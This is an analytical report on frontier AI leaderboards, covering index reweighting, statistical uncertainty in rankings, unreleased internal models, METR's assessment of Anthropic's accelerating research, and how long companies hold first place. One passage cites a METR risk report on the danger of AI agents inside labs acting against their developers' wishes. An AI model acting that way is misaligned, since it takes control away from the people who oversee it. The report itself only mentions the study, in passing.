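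Astra beat Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf by 33.2% to 26.2%, a difference worth 0.7 points on the index. Anthropic's models took the top two places on AA-Briefcase, but under Artificial Analysis's current formula, a lead of 100 rating points there is worth only 0.75 points on the index.

The older tests also counted for less because the two new ones took a quarter of the total weight. That alone would shrink a five-point lead on the older tests to under four points overall. The combined weight of GDPval-AA (a test of professional tasks) and a simulated banking help desk fell from 34% to 15%. This probably helped Astra, which had scored about 45 rating points below its predecessor on GDPval-AA.

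Three days later, in version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which covers business workflows, and moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to the harder 4.0. Astra scored 59.1% on the new Terminal-Bench to Fable 5.1's 52.0%, which shifted the overall gap another 0.7 points in Astra's favor. Its advantage on AutomationBench-AA probably added at least 0.3. Rounding could account for the rest of the change, because a two-point gap between rounded scores can reflect an actual gap of anywhere from just over one point to just under three.

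Even the 0.7 points are uncertain. The narrower gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Journal du Net's comparison would have been worth only 0.2.

### Whether the firm moved the goalposts

The timing of the index changes looked bad. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* shows that the firm published its results for Astra, OpenAI's new model, on 3 September, then changed the index on 4 September and again on 7 September. Both changes helped Astra. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra had tied for first place.

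The firm said it had been preparing version 5 for months and had held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches. It brought some changes forward because models were improving so quickly, and it insisted that each one was justified on its own merits.

To make it harder for developers to train on the tests, it also doubled the weight of tests with private tasks or answers to 40% in version 4.2, then raised it to 45% in version 4.3.

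The details mostly support the firm. If it had been trying to help OpenAI, it would hardly have given the largest new weight to a test that Anthropic led, or used GDPval-AA for eight months before cutting its weight. That cut also reduced the influence of a contestant's own test, since OpenAI had created the dataset behind GDPval-AA. But the firm did choose the week of the changes, and if it had waited until October, Anthropic would have kept a clear lead on the index throughout September.

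Version 5.0, released only four months after version 4.1, was a much larger change. None of the nine tests in version 4.1 remained in its original form. Half the weight went to new or replacement tests of programming, scientific work, physics and specialist knowledge. The firm removed SciCode, a scientific programming test on which Fable 5.1 had beaten Astra.

Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* noted that this overhaul came one day before Google presented Carbon. The newspaper thought the many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks suited expensive American models, while Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. The Chinese developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, but the new tasks may also demand abilities that cheaper models lack.

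Some revisions leave the rankings largely unchanged, as Artificial Analysis (2026) found after a minor one in August 2026. A revision can also change the scale without changing the order much. When the firm introduced version 4.0 in January 2026, the highest score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of tests. On the 657 tasks in AutomationBench-AA, a model gets partial credit for the objectives it completes, but gets zero if it breaks a rule. By that score, Astra came first with 68.5% and Grok 4.6 second with 66.7%. If only fully completed tasks from the same attempts count, Astra is still first, with 41.6%, but Fable 5.1 is second, with 32.1%.

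### How a refit can reverse an order

Because Epoch AI estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, each new set of results can slightly change the old scores. In June 2026, such a change put a different company first.

The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that logs benchmark scores, recorded a wider margin on 16 June than the one in Epoch AI's announcement, which ProPakistani reported. The last two rows come from tables that Epoch published later.

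| Figures | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Aggregate Digest, 16 June | 160.87 | 158.9 | Fable 5 by 1.97 |
| Epoch's announcement, June | 161 | 160 | Fable 5 by 1 |
| Epoch's later June table | 161.00 | 161.29 | GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.29 |
| Epoch's table of 1 September | 162.48 | 161.71 | Fable 5 by 0.77 |

A simplified example shows how this can happen without anyone retesting either model. Suppose model A scores 60% on a benchmark with difficulty 160, and model B scores 50% on a different benchmark with difficulty 161.5. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, A's estimated capability is 162.0 and B's is 161.5. Then several other models do worse than expected on B's benchmark, and Epoch's fit raises that benchmark's difficulty by one point. B's estimate rises to 162.5, which puts it ahead of A.

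### What the intervals allow one to conclude

If Epoch's statistical model is right, an AI model's true capability has a 90% chance of being inside its 90% interval. In the later June table, that interval is 158.16 to 169.22 for Fable 5 and 158.43 to 170.30 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Each interval is 11 to 12 points wide, while the two models' scores differ by 0.29 points.

If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the chance that GPT-5.5 Pro really was the more capable model is about 52%. The errors are probably correlated, because a mistake about a benchmark's difficulty affects every model tested on it. Shared errors partly cancel when one score is subtracted from another, so the order is more certain than it looks from the separate intervals. But even with a correlation of 0.9, the chance would be only about 57%.

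The two models are tied for practical purposes because the gap between them is small relative to their intervals, although overlapping intervals do not prove that the models are equal.

The intervals are also estimates. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in Epoch AI's June and September tables, but its interval narrowed from 8.6 points to 3.2. So a change of leader that looks like a tie in one table can look more convincing in the next, even if the scores hardly move.

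### Three rankings in early November

*Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) compared Artificial Analysis and Arena in the first week of November 2026.

| Model | Company | Rank on Artificial Analysis | Rank on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 4 | 24 |
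| Muse Wonder | Meta | 8 | 3 |

GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the ECI. It had set a record there at its launch, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. The comparison with Carbon is less certain on this index, because Google at first offered Carbon only to cybersecurity defenders, and Epoch may not yet have had the four usable results it needs to score a model.

Carbon's lead on Artificial Analysis was a single point, 60 to 59 over Opus 5.5. On Arena it had 1,526 rating points, with a margin of error of 9. Muse Wonder had 1,513 with a margin of 7, and Opus 5.5 had 1,505 with a margin of 6. On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that a voter prefers the first of two models is:

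P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Carbon's 21-point lead over Opus 5.5 on Arena means that voters would prefer Carbon's answer about 53% of the time. That lead is statistically solid because the two models' error ranges do not overlap. The ranges for Carbon and Muse Wonder do overlap, but Carbon's 13-point lead is larger than the margin of error for the difference, which is about 11 points if the errors are independent. Carbon was therefore probably first on Arena, though by an amount that few users would notice.

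Astra's 36th place is harder to explain. Arena voters judge a single answer by how much they like it, while Artificial Analysis bases half its score on programming and office work that takes a model many steps. Astra's style may also have hurt it. Artificial Analysis found in September that Astra wrote about a third as many tokens as Fable 5.1 and presented its work less well than its predecessor did, although its analysis had improved.

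The rankings also sometimes use different settings for the same model. Souissi lists Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort on Artificial Analysis and at a lower effort on Arena.

### Whether the ECI underrates Claude

Epoch AI has also looked for patterns in benchmark results that a single capability score misses. It used principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of tests on which models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. With two components, the score of model m on benchmark b is roughly:

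score = average_b + g_m × u_b + k_m × v_b

The first component, g, was general capability, since strong models do better on nearly everything. The second, k, separated Claude models from the others, and Epoch's analysts called it "Claudiness". u and v measure how much each benchmark depends on g and k.

The ECI gives each model one number, so it cannot represent the second component. Whether this makes the index underrate Claude, as some readers concluded it must, depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes and how strongly each one affects the fit. Suppose a Claude model has the general capability to score 60% on every test, but gets five points more on coding and five fewer on images. With one test of each kind, its average is still 60%. With three image tests and one coding test it falls to 57.5%, and with three coding tests and one image test it rises to 62.5%.

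Some evidence suggests that Claude does worse on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close behind GPT-5.2 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, which gave half its weight to agents and programming. On the ECI, Gemini 3 Pro was also nearly level with GPT-5.2, but Opus 4.5 was about four points behind, a gap equal to more than three months of progress.

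The evidence from June that the leader changes with the measure is weaker than it first appears. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 almost five points ahead of any other company's model, while the ECI had it level with GPT-5.5 Pro. But the closest rival on the Artificial Analysis index was the standard GPT-5.5, which Fable 5 also beat on the ECI, by 2.4 points in Epoch's June table.

A customer who mainly wants a coding agent should probably rate Claude models somewhat higher than the ECI does. For general capability, though, no mix of tests is neutral. It could equally be that Artificial Analysis overrates Claude by testing so much agent work. The next version of its index rated Fable 5.1 much lower.

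### Votes and developers' own scores

In the best-known criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. They also argued that these companies received far more data from users' votes than others did, and could use it to train models to win on Arena.

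The highest of many noisy ratings tends to be too high. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating would be about 10 points too high on average. That is about half of Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5 in November.

Arena replied that every developer was free to submit more models, and it disputed some of the paper's figures. New votes after a release gradually correct a rating that was too high by luck, but a company that privately tests more versions has a better chance of finding one whose style voters really prefer. Arena's ranking is still good evidence of what its voters like.

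Developers' self-reported scores raise a similar worry. Epoch AI compared developers' results on GPQA Diamond with its own runs, using one model from each company. For seven of these models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the developers' figures were on average 0.6 points higher, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This is evidence against outright exaggeration on this test, but the comparison could not reliably detect a bias of two or three points, which is as large as many of the leads companies announce.

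Developers can gain much more by choosing how to run a test. MindStudio points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard interface. Both scores can be accurate, but only the lower one can fairly be compared with a rival's score on the standard interface.

### Leads that hold on several measures

| Lead | ECI | Other tests | Users' votes |
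|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | first for 352 days | first on most exams and language tests | GPT-4 Turbo first on Arena until March 2024 |
| o1 models, autumn 2024 | first, by a statistically clear margin | far ahead in mathematics and science | mixed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | first, by 2.0 points | ahead of o1 on GPQA Diamond | first on Arena by a significant margin |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | level with GPT-5.5 Pro | first on Artificial Analysis by almost 5 points | Anthropic had the top five places in July |
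| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | first | behind or level on Artificial Analysis | 36th by November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, early November 2026 | not first | first on Artificial Analysis by 1 point | first on Arena |

GPT-4's lead in 2023 is the best supported. OpenAI's lead with o1 is equally clear for problems that require long reasoning, but not for writing that people enjoy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's three-week lead was small on the ECI, but it is better supported than that margin suggests because the model also came first among voters and on separate tests.

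Fable 5 was the best standard model of June 2026 on both indexes, but whether it beat everything OpenAI sold depends on which of Epoch's tables one uses. In September, neither Fable 5.1 nor Astra clearly led in capability. Astra had the better claim on value because it matched Fable 5.1's score on version 4.3 at $3.26 a task instead of $7.63. Carbon had a good claim to a narrow lead in early November.

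In every row, the leader on every general measure came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Positions below first are much less stable. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among companies and Google seventh, behind SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai, but two months later Google was first.

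## Models the laboratories kept unreleased

Public rankings include a model only after its release, when it may be months old and its maker may already have a better one. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models since July. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that it had a base model better at predicting text than the one behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had launched five days earlier.

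Most evidence about unreleased models comes from the companies that made them. It suggests that some public leads, including OpenAI's in April 2026, were smaller than they looked, but it is too weak to rank the three laboratories' internal models.

### How release delays distort a lead

Suppose company A sells a model that scores 150. In January it finishes one that scores 158 but doesn't release it until April. In February company B releases a model that scores 153. B leads the public rankings by three points for two months, although A already has a model five points better than B's. When A releases its new model, the company appears to gain eight points at once.

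This comparison may be unfair to B, which could have its own model in testing that scores 157. Measuring an internal lead requires both companies to disclose their unreleased models.

Delays can change the public order even if both companies hold models back. If a company improves by v points a year and waits d years before each release, then roughly:

public score = internal score − v × d

If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise 14 points a year, a company that waits three months longer than its rival to release a model loses 3.5 points in the public comparison. The new leader's margin was smaller than that in 15 of the 17 changes of leader on the index between March 2024 and September 2026.

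### Early head starts

Anthropic had a working assistant by April 2022 but did not launch Claude until March 2023. According to The Indian Express, METR's assessment of the company includes a 2022 model codenamed "Unreleased 2022". This early assistant did not put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, which finished training GPT-4 in August 2022.

OpenAI also had a long head start on reasoning models. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced OpenAI it could scale up the training of these models. OpenAI released o1-preview more than a year later.

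If Google and Anthropic began work only after seeing o1-preview, they did in months what had taken OpenAI over a year, but they may have started earlier. OpenAI had promising research results in 2023, but not necessarily a model it could have sold then.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, and restricted access to selected organisations. Nine days later it announced Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. The public rankings for that month therefore ranked Anthropic by Opus 4.7, the weaker of the two models.

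Anthropic scored both models on the AECI, its own version of the ECI that also uses internal benchmarks. It fitted a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend, and Opus 4.7 scored one point above it.

The estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up depended on when the faster trend was assumed to begin. If it began with Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second figure depends almost entirely on one good model. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. It credited the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from AI, but withheld the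 details.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people were overreacting to Mythos. METR had estimated that the best models could complete software tasks that take a person up to 16 hours. Marcus objected that the estimate covered only software and counted a model as able to do a task if it succeeded half the time. He also cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Naam had used a Claude model to help convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale, and his graph's score for Claude 3 Opus did not match Epoch's.

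The newsletter writer Benjamin Todd reported that outsiders thought Mythos was on trend, while Anthropic's figures showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both estimates used the same data points from Anthropic, so the outside estimate was not an independent check.

Both views can be right, because they compare Mythos Preview with different trends. Anthropic's figures, adjusted for the nine days between the announcements, imply that Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points better than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 scores 155.9 on the public index, so a rough conversion puts Mythos Preview at about 160.4. Epoch's line through the leading reasoning models of all companies was at about 159.6 on 7 April. Mythos Preview was therefore far above Anthropic's own trend but less than a point above the whole field's, because Anthropic had previously been behind.

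The conversion assumes that a point is about the same size on Anthropic's own index as on the public one. This seems reasonable, since Anthropic's models gained an average of 14.7 points a year on the public index between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.6, close to their rate on Anthropic's index.

On that estimate, Mythos Preview was also almost two points better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the public leader when Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Anthropic would have led for 16 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, although the public record does not show this lead. OpenAI would then have led Mythos Preview by little more than one point, compared with almost six points over Opus 4.7. However, OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 nearly ready on 7 April, so Anthropic's internal models may never have been ahead of OpenAI's.

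Cybersecurity tests support the view that the two companies were close. *How good is Mythos?* reports that GPT-5.5 tied with Mythos Preview on all the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations, including its broader challenges. On a security benchmark run by Microsoft, Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the trend in earlier models' results predicted. OpenAI thus matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's strongest field within weeks, while access to Mythos Preview was restricted to a few customers.

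### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests.

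The Indian Express lists three recent unreleased models:

| Codename | Training completed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model 2 | July |
| Model 3 | August to September |
| Model 4 | September to October |

Model 2 had therefore finished training at least three months before METR published, about twice the median time that a model stays first on the ECI. The codenames do not identify which products, if any, these models later became. Model 4 could be a version of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November.

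METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged that the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The unreleased models affected this result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. As thezvi points out, a single jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, could explain the results from the public models alone. With the internal models included, progress was also faster after Mythos than before.

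### Whether Anthropic sped up or caught up

A company's rate of progress can rise a lot just because it was slow before. Suppose a company improved by 11 points a year while the frontier, meaning the best models of all companies, improved by 15, and both then improve by 21. The company's rate is now 1.9 times what it was, while the frontier's is only 1.4 times. Including other companies' models therefore lowers the estimated speedup if the company used to trail them.

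METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, and the public ECI scores support this. Between August 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's best score rose by 18.1 points and the frontier's by 12.5, so almost a third of Anthropic's gain was catching up with the frontier. The frontier rose at a rate of about 15 points a year, close to its usual pace, so the models released up to June show little acceleration in the field as a whole.

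The other reading is that progress has accelerated at Anthropic, and perhaps elsewhere, but public models do not yet show it. Comparing Anthropic's internal models with its rivals' released ones cannot settle this, because the comparison leaves out the rivals' newest work. The trend among Anthropic's unreleased models suggests that the company's progress really has accelerated. Catching up probably explains part of the 1.9, but it would not by itself keep Anthropic improving quickly after it reached the frontier.

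METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, though Infobae notes that METR considered this number very uncertain. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR treated such reports as very weak evidence.

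Anthropic's earlier reasoning is another reason for doubt. In April its staff reported working about four times as fast with Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times that boost, or about 40-fold. A twelvefold boost is well short of that. Either Anthropic underestimated in April how much faster-working staff speed up research, or other improvements explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

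Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. If he is right, secrecy also protects Anthropic's position, just as OpenAI protected its own by hiding o1's reasoning.

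METR was free to publish conclusions that Anthropic might dislike. According to KSL, it judged that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. But METR studied only Anthropic and used an index that includes private benchmarks, so its assessment cannot show whether Anthropic's unreleased models were better than OpenAI's or Google's.

### OpenAI's measure of its base models

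OpenAI published a different kind of internal evidence on 22 November 2026, in Pachocki's post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures only the base model. OpenAI gives the model text it has not trained on and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Over T tokens, the score is:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ log p(next token | the text before it)

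A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a 50% probability would score 0.69, and one that gave each a 40% probability would score 0.92.

The table combines figures from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* with one from Microsoft. The last column converts each score back into a probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
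|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear at between 0.68 and 0.70, but says it does not know which ones.

According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little. GPT-4.5 was better because it was larger. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was very large. The next internal model was better still. OpenAI attributed the 2026 gains mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and partly to automation, whereas METR thought AI was the main cause of Anthropic's gains.

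The years of flat scores fit the history of reasoning models. OpenAI's base models hardly improved on this measure between GPT-4 and the standard GPT-5.2, yet the company gained about 27 points on the ECI, so most of the progress must have come from later training and from using more computation on each answer. For the same reason, we can't tell from the internal model's better score how far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra it would be as a product.

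Some of the flatness may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi was unsure whether the graph corrects for this. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected that the measurement had produced the curve's shape, and OpenAI conceded that it had little test data. OpenAI probably kept the same tokeniser throughout 2026, which would make that year's gain less likely to be distorted by a tokeniser change.

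### Why the scores do not compare across companies

Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 225. The first model's tokeniser divides the passage into 250 tokens, so its average error per token is 0.90. The second's divides it into 225 tokens, so its average is 1.00. The second model looks worse only because its total error is divided by fewer tokens. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead, which would remove this problem.

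OpenAI's test text comes from its own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Rivals do not normally have that code, and a model trained on similar work can predict it more easily. Pachocki himself listed other weaknesses of the metric: developers train on different data, the lowest achievable score is unknown, and reasoning makes a model more capable without improving its score.

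Microsoft could compare its base model directly with OpenAI's because OpenAI let it use the same test and the two companies share a tokeniser. MAI-2 Base scored close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. No such arrangement covers Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and thezvi called on both to publish their own scores. Even if those scores could not be compared between companies, they would show whether each company's base models were improving faster than before.

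### The evidence on Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind also has unreleased models. In February and March 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns the danger that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes, and does not rank the models.

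Google has also published data on how its staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this and similar data from OpenAI to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. His argument is a reason for caution about METR's result, which applies to well-specified tasks, but it does not show how good Google's unreleased models are.

The timing of Gemini 4 is the best clue to how Google's unreleased models compared. Google must have been developing it in the summer of 2026, when the company's released models were well behind. Google may have been close to Anthropic and OpenAI internally that summer, or it may have made most of the gain in the final months of training.

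## Whether leads have shrunk

Models now lose first place much sooner than GPT-4 did, but companies hold it much longer than individual models do because the leading company often replaces its own model. OpenAI led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on 80% of the days between March 2023 and September 2026. Rivals typically take about three months to match a leading model, compared with almost a year for GPT-4. They were already that fast in 2024, however, and have not clearly sped up since.

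### The case that they have

By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 was at the top for 352 days, while the 17 leaders after it stayed there for a median of about seven weeks.

GPT-4 is only one case, and its lead was the longest, so comparing the later leaders with one another is a better way to tell whether leads are still shrinking. In Epoch's September 2026 data, 16 of their leads had ended. The first eight, from Claude 3 Opus to o3, lasted a median of 47.5 days, and the second eight, from o3-pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, lasted a median of 48. The average fell from 58 days to 46 because none of the second eight led for as long as o1-mini or o1. Including Claude Fable 5's probable 86-day lead would raise the later average to 50. Leads therefore shortened sharply once, after GPT-4, and have changed little since.

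Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that users' votes on Arena had converged too. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the gap between the top two models shrank from 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024, and the gap between the first and the tenth shrank from 11.9% to 5.4% by early 2025. The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), gives the gaps in rating points, which the last column of this table converts with the usual formula for such ratings.

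| Date | Comparison | Gap in points | Chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI 1,322, Google 1,117 | 205 | 76% |
| 2025 edition | first to fourth | about 97 | 64% |
| March 2026 | Anthropic 1,503, OpenAI 1,481 (fourth) | 22 | 53% |

The percentage gaps in the 2025 edition mean little, because the zero point of an Arena rating is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the percentages by almost half without changing the odds of any vote. The gaps in points are meaningful, and they show that voters now have much less reason to prefer one leading company's model over another's.

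Close Arena scores do not mean that the models are equally capable. In March 2026, xAI ranked second on Arena, eight points behind Anthropic, and OpenAI ranked fourth. On the ECI that month, OpenAI ranked first, and xAI's best model was 6.5 points behind, or about five and a half months of progress. Arena votes may converge because all the best models can now easily answer most questions people ask. Stanford HAI also warns that a high Arena rank may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

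Gaps on Arena can also widen again. The best open-weight model was seven points behind the best closed one in August 2024 and 49 points behind in March 2026.

### Days in first place by company

The table below treats a company's consecutive leading models as a single lead. The totals are calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores and release dates, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro is counted from its launch on 25 March 2025 instead of Epoch's date of 31 March. Using Epoch's date would move six days from Google's total to OpenAI's.

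| Company | Took first place | Leading models | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 1 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 1 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 2 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 1 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 2 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 1 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 4 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 1 | 23 |
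| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 4 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 1 | 84 by 1 September |

Adding up each company's days gives these shares:

| Company | Since GPT-4's release | Since GPT-4 lost first place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,014 days (80%) | 662 days (72%) |
| Anthropic | 208 days (16%) | 208 days (23%) |
| Google DeepMind | 45 days (4%) | 45 days (5%) |

From September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI led on 590 of 635 days, or 93% of the time. Google DeepMind took the lead twice, for about three weeks each time. The leading model changed more often than the leading company, with 13 different models holding the lead during the period.

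The result depends on which of Epoch AI's tables one uses. In the June data, GPT-5.5 Pro stayed narrowly ahead of Fable 5, so OpenAI's last run did not end on 9 June. If OpenAI had kept first place all summer, that run would have reached 264 days by September, and the company's share of the time since GPT-4 lost first place would be 82%. Epoch also cautions that its history ranks old models by current estimates, so it can differ from what people saw at the time.

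How much company-level leads have shortened depends on the kind of average. After GPT-4, eight company-level leads had ended by June 2026, with a median length of 78 days. The median gives Google's 22-day lead as much weight as OpenAI's 216-day lead. Longer leads count for more if we instead average the full length of the lead in progress on a random day from that period, which is 62 days for models and 158 for companies. The median time at the top for models suggests that leads are a seventh as long as GPT-4's, but the random-day average for companies suggests they are a little under half as long.

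### Entry lags and matching lags

If rivals have become better at copying, both kinds of lag should have shortened. Entry lags show no clear trend.

| First product | First rival to follow | Second rival to follow |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anthropic, 104 days | Google, 111 days |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Google, 98 days | Anthropic, 165 days |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | OpenAI, 51 days | Google, 121 days |

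The average lag went from 108 days to 132 and then to 86. Only OpenAI's 51 days look fast, and a coding agent is the easiest of the three to imitate. Entry would look much faster now if the series started with the 26-month lag after OpenAI's first instruction-tuned models, but neither rival was selling a language model for most of that time.

Rivals came to take less time to match OpenAI's models. The first model on sale that equalled GPT-3 came after 15 months, and the first to equal GPT-4 came after 352 days. OpenAI's next big advance, the reasoning model, kept the company in front for only 194 days. That overstates how long rivals took to catch up, because OpenAI released the stronger o1 during that time. DeepSeek matched o1-mini after 130 days, and Anthropic matched it after 165.

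The table gives the same lag for every leader on the ECI, because a few famous cases could mislead. The lag is the number of days until any other company released a model that scored at least as high, based on Epoch AI's September scores. In the last column, a score up to half a point lower also counts, since Epoch cannot measure such small differences reliably.

| Leading models released in | Number | Median matching lag | With half a point of tolerance |
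|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 352 days | 352 days |
| 2024 | 6 | 78 days | 62 days |
| 2025 | 7 | 103 days | 56 days |
| January to April 2026 | 3 | 96 days | 70 days |

Either way, rivals caught up with the leading models of 2024 several times as fast as they had with GPT-4, and they have not clearly become faster since. The individual lags vary a lot. It took 216 days for another company to fully match OpenAI's o3, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 84 days.

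Rivals also take longer to match a leading model than that model spends in first place. GPT-5.4 Pro was first for 49 days before another OpenAI model replaced it, but no rival matched it for 96 days.

### What staggered releases do to a ranking

A simple example shows how much a ranking can depend on release dates. Suppose three companies, A, B and C, improve their research at the same steady rate. Each releases a model every 120 days, and each release is as good as the company's research on that day. A releases on day 0, B on day 40, C on day 80 and A again on day 120.

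If the companies are equally good, every release takes first place because it is the newest, and each company leads for 40 days at a time. The frequent changes of leader make the ranking look fiercely contested, even though no company is gaining on the others.

Now suppose that A is 60 days ahead in research, so its release on day 0 is as good as what its rivals could release on day 60. B's release on day 40 is therefore worse than A's. C's release on day 80 is better and takes first place, which A regains on day 120. A leads for 80 of every 120 days and C for the other 40. B never leads, even though its research is as advanced as C's, because it always releases 40 days after A, before it can match A's latest release.

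More generally, A's model stays in first place until A releases another one, or until a rival releases a model and the gap between the two releases is longer than A's research lead. The table shows what happens if all three companies start releasing twice as often.

| A's research lead | A release every 120 days | A release every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| none | A leads a third of the time, for 40 days at a time | A leads a third of the time, for 20 days at a time |
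| 30 days | a third, for 40 days at a time | two thirds, for 40 days at a time |
| 60 days | two thirds, for 80 days at a time | always, with a new model every 60 days |
| 90 days | always, with a new model every 120 days | always, with a new model every 60 days |

If companies are equal, doubling the pace of releases halves the time each model spends at the top, even though no company's position in research has changed. If one company is 60 days ahead, the same doubling cuts each of its models' time at the top from 80 days to 60, but makes the company's lead permanent. Faster releases can therefore shorten the leads of individual models while lengthening a company's lead. OpenAI's run from December 2025 to June 2026, when four of its models led in succession, resembles this pattern.

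The model also shows that a ranking is a poor measure of small advantages. With a release every 120 days, a company that is 30 days ahead leads no more often than it would if the companies were evenly matched.

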